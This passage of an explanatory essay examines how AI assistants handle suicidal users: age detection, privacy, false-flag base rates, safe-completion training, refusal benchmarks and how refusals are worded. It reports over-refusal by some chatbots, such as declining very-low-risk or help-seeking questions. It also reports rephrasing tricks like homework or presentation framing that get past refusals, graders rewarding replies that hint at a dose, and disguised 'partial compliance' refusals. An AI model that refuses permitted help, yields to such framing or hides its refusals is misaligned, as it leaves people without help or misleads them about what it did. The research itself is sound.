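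The age estimate can be wrong in both directions. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would leave some 12 million young people without the protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the teenage version and objected that having to prove their age was intrusive. To do so, they give a selfie or an identity document to the company Persona, which deletes it within seven days and doesn't pass it to OpenAI.

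The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) later found a larger gap. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may not have used the accounts as real teenagers would, which could mislead a system that looks at habits. But a user's statement that they are 13 is strong evidence of their age, and the main model evidently had that information. It seems that the information either didn't reach the system that sets the protections or wasn't given enough weight.

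### The privacy objection

To find users at risk, a detection system also has to read the messages of users who aren't. Wrigley and Hanson see a conflict between this and data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and keep no more personal data than it needs. The conflict is becoming a legal one because a growing number of American states require companion chatbot providers to detect signs of suicidal thoughts.

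Other critics worry about who else will see the data. EFF, an American digital rights group, calls chat logs "tempting targets for law enforcement" and argues that police should always need a warrant to get them. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Answer To ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) argues that holding companies liable for suicides predictably leads them to watch all their users more closely.

Companies' terms and practices give these worries some basis. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) reviewed the privacy terms of several chatbots and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations. Some of the terms let the provider keep reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for seven years. People already read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used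 leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models.

The objection applies more to some kinds of detection than to others. The main model has to read the man's message to answer it, so noticing his distress in that conversation requires no extra data. Safety summaries do require extra data, because OpenAI has to keep a note about something he might have wanted forgotten. Age prediction goes further by profiling users' habits, even if they never mention their feelings. A distressed person would probably mind human review most. Someone who has told an assistant what they couldn't tell their family may not want a stranger at the company to read it, and may write less if they expect that.

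### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not at risk, because so few users are. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 were at risk. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 1,425 people who were at risk and 9,985 who were not. Both rates are invented, and they are fairly generous given how often the experts in the crisis study disagreed.

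| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

The detector flags 11,410 people, of whom 1,425 are at risk. About one flag in eight is right.

Catching more of the people at risk would hardly change this, because even if the detector found all 1,500, only 13% of its flags would be correct. Cutting false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others instead of 1%, nearly six in ten flags would be correct. But the first people a stricter detector missed would be those who, like the man, give only indirect cues.

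A detector that checks each message separately also has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag.

### What a flag can reasonably trigger

Seven of every eight flagged people in the example are not at risk, so whatever a flag triggers must be tolerable to them. A banner with a helpline number easily meets this requirement. The 9,985 people flagged by mistake see a line of text they don't need, and some may find it irritating or feel watched. The 1,425 who are at risk get a number they might use.

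When a user is not at risk, the harm done by a refusal depends on how much the assistant refuses. If the assistant withholds only the dose, a parent who wants to know whether a medicine is dangerous can ask a pharmacist, which is a bearable nuisance. The parent loses much more if the assistant refuses to discuss medicines at all or becomes guarded for the rest of the conversation.

Calling the police fails the test, because it would send officers to seven homes where nobody was at risk for every one where somebody was. When somebody was at risk, the officers' arrival might save a life, or it might frighten the person out of ever asking for help again. 988's counsellors send help without consent only as a last resort, after talking to the caller, and a classifier's flag is much weaker evidence than that conversation. In 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police,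 out of respect for users' privacy. It does notify the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people.

Human reviewers can filter out false alarms before they lead to anything drastic, but only if there are few enough flags to read. At the rates in the example, a billion ChatGPT users would produce about 11.4 million flags a week. Checking each for two minutes would take about 9,500 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

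So it makes sense to set a low threshold for showing a banner and a much higher one for involving another person. But a high threshold can miss people at risk. When testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, the linked parent accounts received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI may have wanted to spare parents false alarms, but such alerts could miss a teenager who is in danger on the first day of using an account.

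### Asking the user

An assistant that isn't sure what a message means can ask. In the man's case, it could respond to what he wrote about his job and his family, and then ask whether he is thinking about killing himself. The models in the crisis study tended to skip this question when a message was indirect. If the person is safe, a question is also easier to tolerate than most other responses, because they can say so and move on. The research on crisis lines and questionnaires gives little reason to think that asking does harm.

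Suppose the assistant in the base-rate example asks all 11,410 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, and 80% of those at risk say yes, along with 2% of the others, perhaps because they misread the question or are joking. These percentages are again invented. About 1,140 people at risk and 200 others would say yes, so a flag followed by a yes would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 12% for the flag alone.

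A denial would be less conclusive. In the same example, 285 people at risk would say no, along with about 9,785 others. The chance that someone who says no is at risk would fall to just under 3%, still almost 19 times the rate among all users. People also have a motive to deny it if they suspect that saying yes will stop them getting the answer they want or bring the police. If the man says he is only curious, the assistant can believe him enough to stop sounding alarmed, but it shouldn't treat his denial as a reason to give him the dose.

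## Separating the request to refuse from the person to support

However the man answers when asked about suicide, the assistant still has to decide how much of his message to decline. The only part it must decline is his question about the dose.

### Refusing a topic and refusing a request

A model can refuse by topic, declining any message that mentions suicide or self-harm, or by request, declining only the particular help that would be dangerous. Topic refusal is easier to build because the model only has to recognise a subject, sometimes from a single word. But a model that refuses this way also turns away a teacher who asks about suicide-prevention programmes and anyone who asks how to help a suicidal friend. To refuse by request, a model has to work out what its answer would enable this person to do.

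OpenAI's earlier training made refusals kinder but no narrower, since the model still either complied or refused. Under the rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a model that declined a suicidal user's question had to include an empathetic apology, whereas an ordinary refusal needed only a statement that the model couldn't help.

### How OpenAI trains safe completion

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5. They argue that training a model to refuse makes it too sensitive to wording. They gave o3, an older OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a compound used in fireworks. It fully answered the request phrased as an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. A suicidal person who presented his question as pharmacology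 homework could get an answer from a model in the same way.

Safe-completion training scores the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It has two stages. In the first, the model learns from sample answers by another model that had the safety policy in front of it. These samples teach it to choose between answering in full, giving only general guidance, and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, the model writes its own replies, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score, or reward, for a reply is

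r = h × s

Here s measures safety and h measures helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. A reply that fully complies with the policy has s = 1, a serious violation has s = 0, and a minor violation falls in between. The helpfulness score covers both doing what the user asked (direct help) and supporting the user's wellbeing and goals in other ways (indirect help), such as offering alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly.

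Multiplying the two scores prevents a model from making up for danger with helpfulness. If the scores were added, a full answer to a dangerous question (s = 0, h = 1) would score 1, the same as a perfectly safe reply that didn't help at all (s = 1, h = 0). Multiplying gives both a 0, so when the model can't safely do what the user asked, it can score well only by helping indirectly.

### Three replies to the man

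The assistant could give the man a hard refusal (a plain statement that it will not help), a full answer or a safe completion. This table uses invented scores to show the reward each response would receive.

| Reply | What the man gets | What the assistant withholds | s | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A statement that the assistant can't help | The dose, and any response to what he wrote about his job and family | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
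| Full answer | The dose, perhaps with a warning and a helpline number | Nothing he asked for | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Safe completion | A plain statement that the assistant won't give a dose, a response to what he wrote, a question about suicide, and help getting the medicine out of reach | The dose | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The safe completion also works if the man is only a careful parent. He can protect his children without knowing the dangerous dose, because he should lock the medicine up or take it back to a pharmacy whatever that dose is. If someone in the house has already swallowed some, the assistant should tell him at once that he needs emergency services.

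Adding a warning to the full answer doesn't make it safe, though it can look like a compromise, because the user still has the instructions. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that Grok-4-fast often paired a superficial caution with instructions that a user could act on.

The man's question is also harder to answer partially than the ones Yuan and colleagues had in mind. A model can answer a question about fireworks with general safety principles, but the man is asking for a number, and any approximation useful to him would also be dangerous. His case is closer to the aim of *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method that keeps the refusal and steers the model to add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

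The reward can also favor an unsafe reply. If a reply hints at the dose, and the grader treats the hint as a minor violation (s = 0.8) but considers the reply perfectly helpful, it earns 0.8 and beats the safe completion. The method therefore protects the man only if the graders treat any information about means of suicide as a serious violation and give real credit for supporting him. On the scale that Yuan and colleagues used to test finished models, a reply that offers only general wellbeing guidance gets 2 points out of 4, and full marks require a full answer. That scoring is reasonable for a coding question but would undervalue a good reply to a suicidal person.

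Safe-completion training did well in tests. The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts about crime, sexual content, hate speech and private information. They also had people review replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%. Its unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. None of these tests covered self-harm, although OpenAI did mention safe completions when it explained how GPT-5 handles sensitive conversations.

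OpenAI couldn't apply the policy behind these tests to suicide without changing it. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, such as blowing up a building, the policy requires the model to disengage and withhold even general information that it would otherwise give. A model that treated a suicidal user this way would withdraw at the point where a crisis counsellor starts asking about plans.

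### Thirty questions about suicide

In October 2024, before OpenAI introduced safe completions, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues tested whether chatbots declined the right questions. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that they wrote 30 questions, which ranged from national statistics and requests for support to questions about carrying out an attempt. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated the risk of answering each one directly, and the team sorted the questions into five risk levels by average rating.

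The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times apiece, which produced 9,000 replies. Two of them then coded each reply as direct if it gave specific information in answer to the question, and as not direct if it was a refusal, a deflection or a generic message.

At the extremes of risk, the chatbots mostly did what the clinicians would have wanted. None directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk one. They did much worse in between. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and Claude 69%, including questions about how lethal different means are. ChatGPT answered low-risk questions slightly less often, 73% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Across the three chatbots, the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly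 between very-low-risk questions and those rated low, medium or high, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025).

The chatbots also declined questions they should have answered. Gemini directly answered only 20% of high-risk questions, but it also answered only 25% of the very-low-risk ones, and it declined to state how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT's refusals did more to keep people from help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) quotes the finding that ChatGPT did not directly answer any therapeutic question, including one asking for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A person at risk could therefore have got information about lethality from ChatGPT more easily than a list of places to find help.

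The study appeared on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review, found the same pattern beyond the study's 30 questions. Across four studies, chatbots did adequately at the extremes of risk and failed in between.

An important limitation of McBain's measure is that the coders could put a reply that withheld only the dangerous part of an answer and helped with everything else in the same category as "I can't help with that". The study can show that a chatbot gave out information it should have withheld, but a low rate of direct answers doesn't show that it replied well. Petrova also notes that a chatbot may have declined some questions because of a keyword rather than an understanding of the risk.

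### Later tests with the same questions

Two groups have since repeated the test on newer models. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5 in *Beyond Simulations*. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), including McBain, tested five companies' models in March 2026 for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They put each question to both the consumer app and the bare model that developers can build into their own products. Together the studies show how often successive OpenAI models gave direct answers.

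| OpenAI model | Very low risk | High risk | Very high risk | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 78% | 0% | McBain's team |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 33.6% | 0% | Stamatis and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 78.8% | 13.7% | Stamatis and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56.2% | 0.2% | Stamatis and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3, developer access | 100% | 61.4% | 0.2% | Cantor and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT app | 100% | 40.6% | 5.8% | Cantor and colleagues |

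The models did not become steadily more cautious. GPT-5 answered fewer than half as many high-risk questions as GPT-4o mini, but its successor, GPT-5.1, lost all of that gain. Comparisons between teams need care. A second version of *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash gave direct answers 22% of the time across all 30 questions, whereas Cantor and colleagues got 71% from a preview of the same model through developer access. Either the preview behaved very differently or the two teams ran or scored the test differently.

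The clearest new result is that apps directly answered far fewer very-high-risk questions than the bare models inside them. Across the five companies, the bare models answered 24.8% and the apps 4.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the bare model answered 48% and the app none. An app can add instructions and filters to the model. A developer who builds a game or a tutoring service on the bare model doesn't get these protections automatically, so a distressed user of that product may get an answer that Claude's own app would not have given.

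Most chatbots now answer people who ask for help. Four of the 30 questions in Cantor's study ask for advice or resources for someone with suicidal thoughts and are rated low or medium risk. The models answered these four directly 99.7% of the time through developer access and 86% of the time through the apps. Grok's app accounted for most of the shortfall. In 100 attempts, it never directly answered a user who reported having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, though some of its replies may still have included a helpline. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 and found that almost every first reply to a disclosure recommended outside help and that 72.6% asked about the user's safety.

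A product can still score well on dangerous questions by refusing nearly everything. Stamatis and several colleagues at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health support chatbot Ash, tested it alongside the GPT-5 models. Ash directly answered none of the high-risk questions, 18% of the medium-risk ones, 27% of the low-risk ones and only 5% of the very-low-risk ones, so its caution hardly followed the clinicians' ratings. The researchers present its low rate of direct answers as a safety advantage, which it is for high-risk questions, but somebody who asks Ash whether a law reduces suicides will usually not get an answer.

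Avoiding danger can also leave a reply with little useful content. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content, and suggests that chatbots may have become too cautious.

### Telling a model what a post is and what to do about it

Safe completion requires the model to write a good reply after withholding the dangerous part. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel and colleagues tested what improves such replies by varying the instructions given to the models with each post. Each prompt included a label describing the post, the clinicians' protocol, both, or neither. Labels for the Reddit posts named themes such as loneliness, but those in the other two collections recorded only that a human annotator had marked the post as self-harm.

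This design has four conditions. The table shows how often Phi-4-mini, the model that refused most, refused the Reddit posts and how many of its replies had at least one fault.

| | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Without a label | Refused 21.5%; fault in 49.3% | Refused 10.7%; fault in 5.2% |
| With a label | Refused 18.6%; fault in 59.4% | Refused 0.7%; fault in 3.0% |

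As with Llama-3.1-8B, labels tended to make models more likely to engage without improving their replies. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with a fault also rose significantly for GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-27B, and it did not fall significantly for any model. Results on the other two collections were mixed. On posts from X, labels made Gemma-3-27B less likely to overlook what the person had written, but they raised the share of its replies with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included unwarranted advice to escalate and irrelevant or unreliable sources of support.

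When the researchers suppressed refusal inside two of the models, the replies mostly became riskier. A developer who simply trains a model to stop refusing suicidal users may therefore fix that failure but make the model's replies riskier.

The protocol worked much better because it specified what the models should do at each of three levels of concern. In a crisis, the model should state its concern, acknowledge the distress in a sentence or two, give emergency and helpline contacts, encourage the person to reach someone who can be with them, and ask whether they are safe. The response should be about 150 words, without coping exercises or attempts to argue the person out of their feelings. At the middle level, the model should ask about suicidal thoughts and may offer a simple coping step. At the lowest level, it should respond with empathy and practical help, and raise suicide only if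 the post warrants it.

With the protocol alone, only 2.2% to 5.2% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, depending on the model. The protocol made a significant difference in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the two exceptions both involved posts from X. When the models also received the labels, faults fell significantly in all 24, so a label seems to be useful once the model has instructions for acting on it.

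Some of this improvement may come from how the researchers measured it, because the protocol asks for things that the checklist rewards, such as acknowledging the disclosure. The AI model GPT-5-nano scored every reply without information about which instructions the other model had received, but the scores still partly show that models can follow instructions. They do not show whether a suicidal person would feel helped by a 150-word reply built to a fixed plan. A crisis counsellor would go on to make a safety plan with the person.

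Before an assistant could use the protocol with the man, a developer would also need to add a rule that the model withholds means information at every level. The study's posts were disclosures, and the protocol's safety rules do not cover requests for such information. Read literally, its criteria might even put him at the lowest level, because his message contains only one of the listed signs, feeling like a burden. The model would then have instructions to give him practical help with what he asked. A more careful model would treat the question about the dose as a possible plan and the message as a crisis. With the added rule, the developer does not have to depend on that judgement to keep the information from him.

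### Harm reduction and diet advice

The dangerous part of a request is harder to identify when the same information could protect one user and injure another.

Harm reduction means making a risky behaviour less dangerous without first requiring the person to stop. Services for people who use drugs hand out naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. An assistant has good reason to offer this kind of help because some users will go ahead whatever it replies. A person who injures himself to cope with distress may not be able to stop tonight, and if the assistant won't discuss the self-harm, he may leave an injury untreated. But a clinician who offers harm reduction usually knows the patient and can check on him next week. An assistant often doesn't know the user and can't check on him later, and a lonely user may take its advice as approval of the behaviour.

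When a user has shown signs of distress, it helps to consider whether advice would still protect them if they wanted to die. Advice to have someone nearby, call an ambulance early or get an injury treated would still protect them. An upper limit for a dose fails this test because it also tells them what is dangerous, and advice on injuring oneself more safely fails because it also tells them how to do it. The test would be too strict for a user who shows no sign of distress and wants to avoid an accident, so the assistant again has to judge the person as well as the request.

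Models currently handle drugs and eating disorders less carefully than suicide. Stamatis and colleagues tested models without an app's protections, using a published set of prompts designed to draw out harmful content. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 29% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, 45% of those about drugs and 54% of those about eating disorders. Adding to the prompt that the answer was for a presentation raised GPT-5.1's rate of harmful replies about eating disorders from 58% to 83%.

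Requests for diet advice are especially awkward to handle because most people can use the advice safely. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people concerned about eating disorders. That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, including to count calories. The association took Tessa offline within days. Researchers had designed the chatbot to deliver a scripted prevention programme, but Cass, the company that ran it, had later added AI-generated answers.

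Tessa's advice would have been unremarkable on a general fitness website, but it was dangerous for the people likely to read it. The chatbot's operators knew that it served people at risk of eating disorders, so they could have ruled out calorie targets for every user without needing it to detect who was at risk. A general-purpose assistant has to rely on what a user discloses. If she mentions an eating disorder, the assistant can decline to set a calorie target and still help her follow her dietitian's meal plan, or talk about why dinner frightens her. Refusing to discuss food at all would leave her without help at mealtimes.

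### A goodbye letter and a threat

Suppose the man asks for help writing a goodbye letter to his family instead of asking about a dose. A rule that barred only information about suicide methods would let the assistant write the letter. But preparing a letter can be a sign of intent, and the assistant would be helping him prepare for suicide. An interview in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) lists writing a suicide note among the things that a minimum safety benchmark should forbid.

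An assistant should not refuse to write every goodbye letter, since a dying patient may want to leave one for her children and an emigrant may want to write one to his friends. It can usually tell such letters from suicide notes by asking what the letter is for. If the man confirms that he plans to kill himself, the assistant should decline to write the farewell, ask how soon he intends to act, and offer to help him write a different message, perhaps one that tells his brother how bad things have become and asks him to come over. This helps him tell his family, which he finds hard, without treating his death as settled.

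He might also write that he will kill himself if the assistant refuses to tell him the dose. Answering can't be the safer option, because the dose would make it easier for him to do what he is threatening. But the threat makes refusal look dangerous, and an assistant trained to please might give in. The assistant can take the threat completely seriously and still withhold the dose. It doesn't have to decide whether he is manipulating it or desperate, because in either case he has now stated an intention to die, which calls for more urgent questions about his safety and about who can be with him.

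The argument for refusing is weaker if a user threatens suicide to get something forbidden but unrelated to suicide, such as a sexual story. Providing it wouldn't directly endanger them, and a person in the assistant's position might well bend a minor rule to gain time. But agreeing would teach the user that they get more when they threaten to die, and it wouldn't address the reason for the threat. The assistant can offer its attention without agreeing to the demand. None of McBain's 30 questions contains a threat like this, so the tests built on them can't measure how chatbots respond to one.

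### The autonomy argument

All these replies assume that the assistant may withhold information from an adult for his own good. People who put great weight on autonomy would object that the man is entitled to make decisions about his own body and life, and that the facts about a medicine are not secret. They would say that refusing because he sounded sad treats him as less competent than a cheerful stranger who asks the same question, and punishes him for being honest. Samaritans accepts part of this reasoning, since it lets callers decide for themselves whether to live.

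The usual reply is that a suicidal crisis can distort a person's judgement and may pass. Crisis counsellors have often seen a person's intention weaken within a single conversation, so acting on it tonight may not serve what he would want next week. Wrongly giving the dose is also a much worse mistake than wrongly withholding it, because a man in crisis may die, whereas a competent man would have to ask a pharmacist instead.

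Refusing is worthwhile even if the information is easy to find, because looking elsewhere takes time, during which the user may change his mind or somebody may come home. Declining to help is a much smaller interference than sending police to his door. He remains free to look the answer up, end the conversation or ignore every suggestion, and respect for his autonomy doesn't oblige anyone else to assist him. Samaritans respects the caller's decision while running a service meant to prevent suicide.

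The objection is stronger when an assistant refuses to discuss a whole topic. A terminally ill woman who asks what her country's law allows at the end of life wants to understand a decision that may be hers to make, and the assistant can explain the law without describing how anyone dies. An adult also has a reasonable claim to talk about wanting to die without being lectured or having to agree to ring anyone. Respecting the man's autonomy also means being candid with him about the refusal. If the assistant pretends not to know the dose, or quietly changes the subject, he can't make an informed choice about what to do next.

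## How refusals are worded and how distressed users receive them

Once the assistant has decided to tell the man plainly that it won't give him the dose, it still has to word the refusal. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how refusals affect people who use language models for mental health support. They surveyed 32 of these users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted a reply as a refusal if it didn't engage with a request in the way the user could expect, even if it never explicitly said no.

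### Ratings close to neutral

The survey participants read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological impact of each on a seven-point scale, from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for short-term impact (the same day) and 4.07 for long-term impact (days, weeks or more).

The middle of the scale is 4, so these ratings don't show that refusals are harmful on average. The accounts came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, and that probably pulled the ratings down. The long-term figure is the participants' guess, since nobody followed the people in the accounts. With groups this small, the gap between users and professionals could easily be chance. Opinions varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.92 among users, so some users must have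 thought a refusal clearly harmful and others clearly helpful.

Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused themselves, so the interviews are better evidence of why a refusal can hurt than of how often it does.

### Five phases of a refusal

Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases, the first of which begins before the user asks for anything risky. One man had read about people who talked to chatbot characters and heard about his friends' wonderful conversations with ChatGPT, and he came to think of it as something like a friend. When it declined to discuss a subject, he thought, "how dare you? You're my friend". Another user felt "kind of betrayed" when a model wouldn't help him in an online quarrel, although he knew it was a machine with safety rules.

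In the second phase, something the user writes triggers the refusal. A man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He stopped feeling safe and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A woman asked about uses of a prayer, and the model replied that it couldn't break curses for her, which she found insulting. Neither had asked for anything dangerous, so better wording wouldn't have fixed these refusals. Both suggested the model should have asked what they meant.

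Users described feeling shame, anger and loss in response to the third phase, the wording itself. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend became "very angry, very sad" and felt he was losing a friend. A professional warned that someone who feels hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". That would be especially dangerous for the man in the composite case, who already believes he is a burden.

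The fourth phase is the referral that ends many refusals, and the fifth is what the user does afterwards. One user moved to Gemini, Google's assistant. Another accepted that the machine was trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. His change of mind shows that a user's immediate anger is a poor way to judge a refusal, although someone with no help nearby might never have changed their mind.

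One therapist told Tang and colleagues that clients often feel betrayed when she has to intervene because of their suicidal intent. She said she can hope to rebuild the relationship afterwards, but doubted that an AI could do the same.

### Hard and soft refusals

The users in the interviews distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft refusals that changed the subject. Both kinds could feel like a sudden loss of support.

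One woman, who had begun confiding in ChatGPT after a parent's death, felt shame at her first hard refusal. Over time, she came to prefer hard refusals because "they're easy to identify", and she could tell that something she had written had triggered the system. She called soft refusals camouflage because they mixed stock phrases into paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and she could no longer tell which parts to trust. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers.

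Her view is only one opinion, but her reasoning applies to the man. If the assistant responds to his question about the dose with a paragraph about sleep, he can't tell whether it misunderstood him, lacked the answer or refused. He may rephrase the question, or start to doubt the parts of the reply that respond to his distress.

An experiment with far more people seems to favour soft refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to play users with harmless or malicious motives and collected 3,840 ratings of replies to their requests. The replies answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, declined but offered related information, or gave vague general information without mentioning a refusal. Participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone malicious, and flat refusals least. The vague replies, which the researchers call partial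 compliance, lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did.

Partial compliance in this sense is a disguised refusal, which Zheng and colleagues describe as creating "an illusion of compliance". Participants liked it more than an open refusal with related help, which suggests that candour makes a refusal less welcome. But each participant met each kind of refusal only once and had nothing at stake, so they were in the position of the newcomers who, the woman thought, would find soft refusals gentler. The experiment can't show how they would have felt after months of such replies. For a distressed user, candour seems worth using even if it is less welcome, since the people whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed valued honesty above warmth.

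### Who gets the blame

The reason an assistant gives for refusing implies who is responsible for the refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by reason. In 70% of refusals, the model appealed to ethics, for instance by calling the request harmful or illegal, which puts the responsibility on the user. The model gave no reason in 23%, cited its rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to help in 1%.

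Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the gentlest, with the most empathy and apologies, but about 40% of them still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Some of these may have been mild, since the category includes replies that simply call the act harmful. Li and colleagues analysed only the text of the refusals, not how people reacted. Their concern is still reasonable, because people with suicidal thoughts often already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance asks staff not to judge them.

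The assistant could give the man any of these reasons:

| Wording | Who is responsible | Likely effect on the man |
|---|---|---|
| "Asking for that is harmful." | He is | It tells someone who feels like a burden that he has also done wrong. |
| "My guidelines don't allow me to answer." | The company | It doesn't accuse him, but it gives no reason that concerns him and may sound like an official notice. |
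| "I'm still learning how to talk about this." | The system, for lack of skill | It spares him blame, but it is untrue if the model could state the dose. |
| "I won't tell you, because the answer could put you in danger." | The assistant, for a stated reason | It is true and doesn't condemn him, but he may argue with it. |

The third wording resembles a message in the companion app Replika, which the woman who disliked soft refusals found more positive than a hard refusal. This wording works well if the system handles a subject badly. If the man found out that the assistant could have answered, he would have reason to distrust everything else it had told him. Another user suggested that an AI could explain that it makes mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt anyone. This is a good reason for caution with medical advice in general, but in the man's case a correct answer is as dangerous as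 a mistaken one.

Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. It isn't clear that distressed users have lost much, because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" had become a formula in which "sorry" referred to the request rather than the person's trouble.

### What explanations can and can't do

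*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reason makes a refusal easier to accept. The 599 participants each rated 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals among those replies, and some groups saw a reason with each refusal.

When participants saw two refusals, adding a reason raised their satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Every group that saw refusals was less satisfied with them than with false answers, even though participants had recognised the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

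The model in this experiment refused because it had too little or conflicting information, not because an answer was dangerous, and the participants had no personal stake in the questions. The results therefore can't predict how the man would react. But they suggest that a stock explanation stops helping when a user sees it repeatedly, and Varadarajan and colleagues found something similar in a survey of people with mental health problems. Of those surveyed, 81.2% had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received more of them reported worse outcomes after their conversations. The survey doesn't establish which caused which.

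People also differ in what they want from a refusal. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) showed 22 creative writers refusals of ordinary writing requests, varying the reason, the tone and whether the AI asked a question first. The writers' reactions depended on their beliefs about writing, the stage of their work and the role they wanted the AI to play. In a preparatory study, one writer thought that asking about the motive for a request would make the refusal gentler.

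None of these experiments tested refusals on distressed people asking about self-harm, so support for any particular wording comes partly from interviews and clinical judgement.

### Harm from an abrupt refusal

Some users describe psychological harm from a chatbot suddenly ending an emotionally charged conversation for safety reasons. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) name this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They call it secondary because the protective measure causes it, much as a treatment can have side effects.

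Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, which concerns how people form bonds and react to losing them. In their account, a person who confides in a chatbot gradually comes to feel safe with it, and a scripted warning breaks that feeling just when the person most needs steadiness. The person feels rejected or ashamed, and may become less willing to seek help from an AI or from people. They compare the sudden cut-off to ending therapy without a transition, which counts as abandonment and breaches professional ethics.

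Ni and Yang's account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Their main example is one anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot before a safety warning interrupted. Nobody has measured how often this harm occurs or separated it from the distress a person already felt before the conversation. Ni and Yang present the concept as a starting point for such research.

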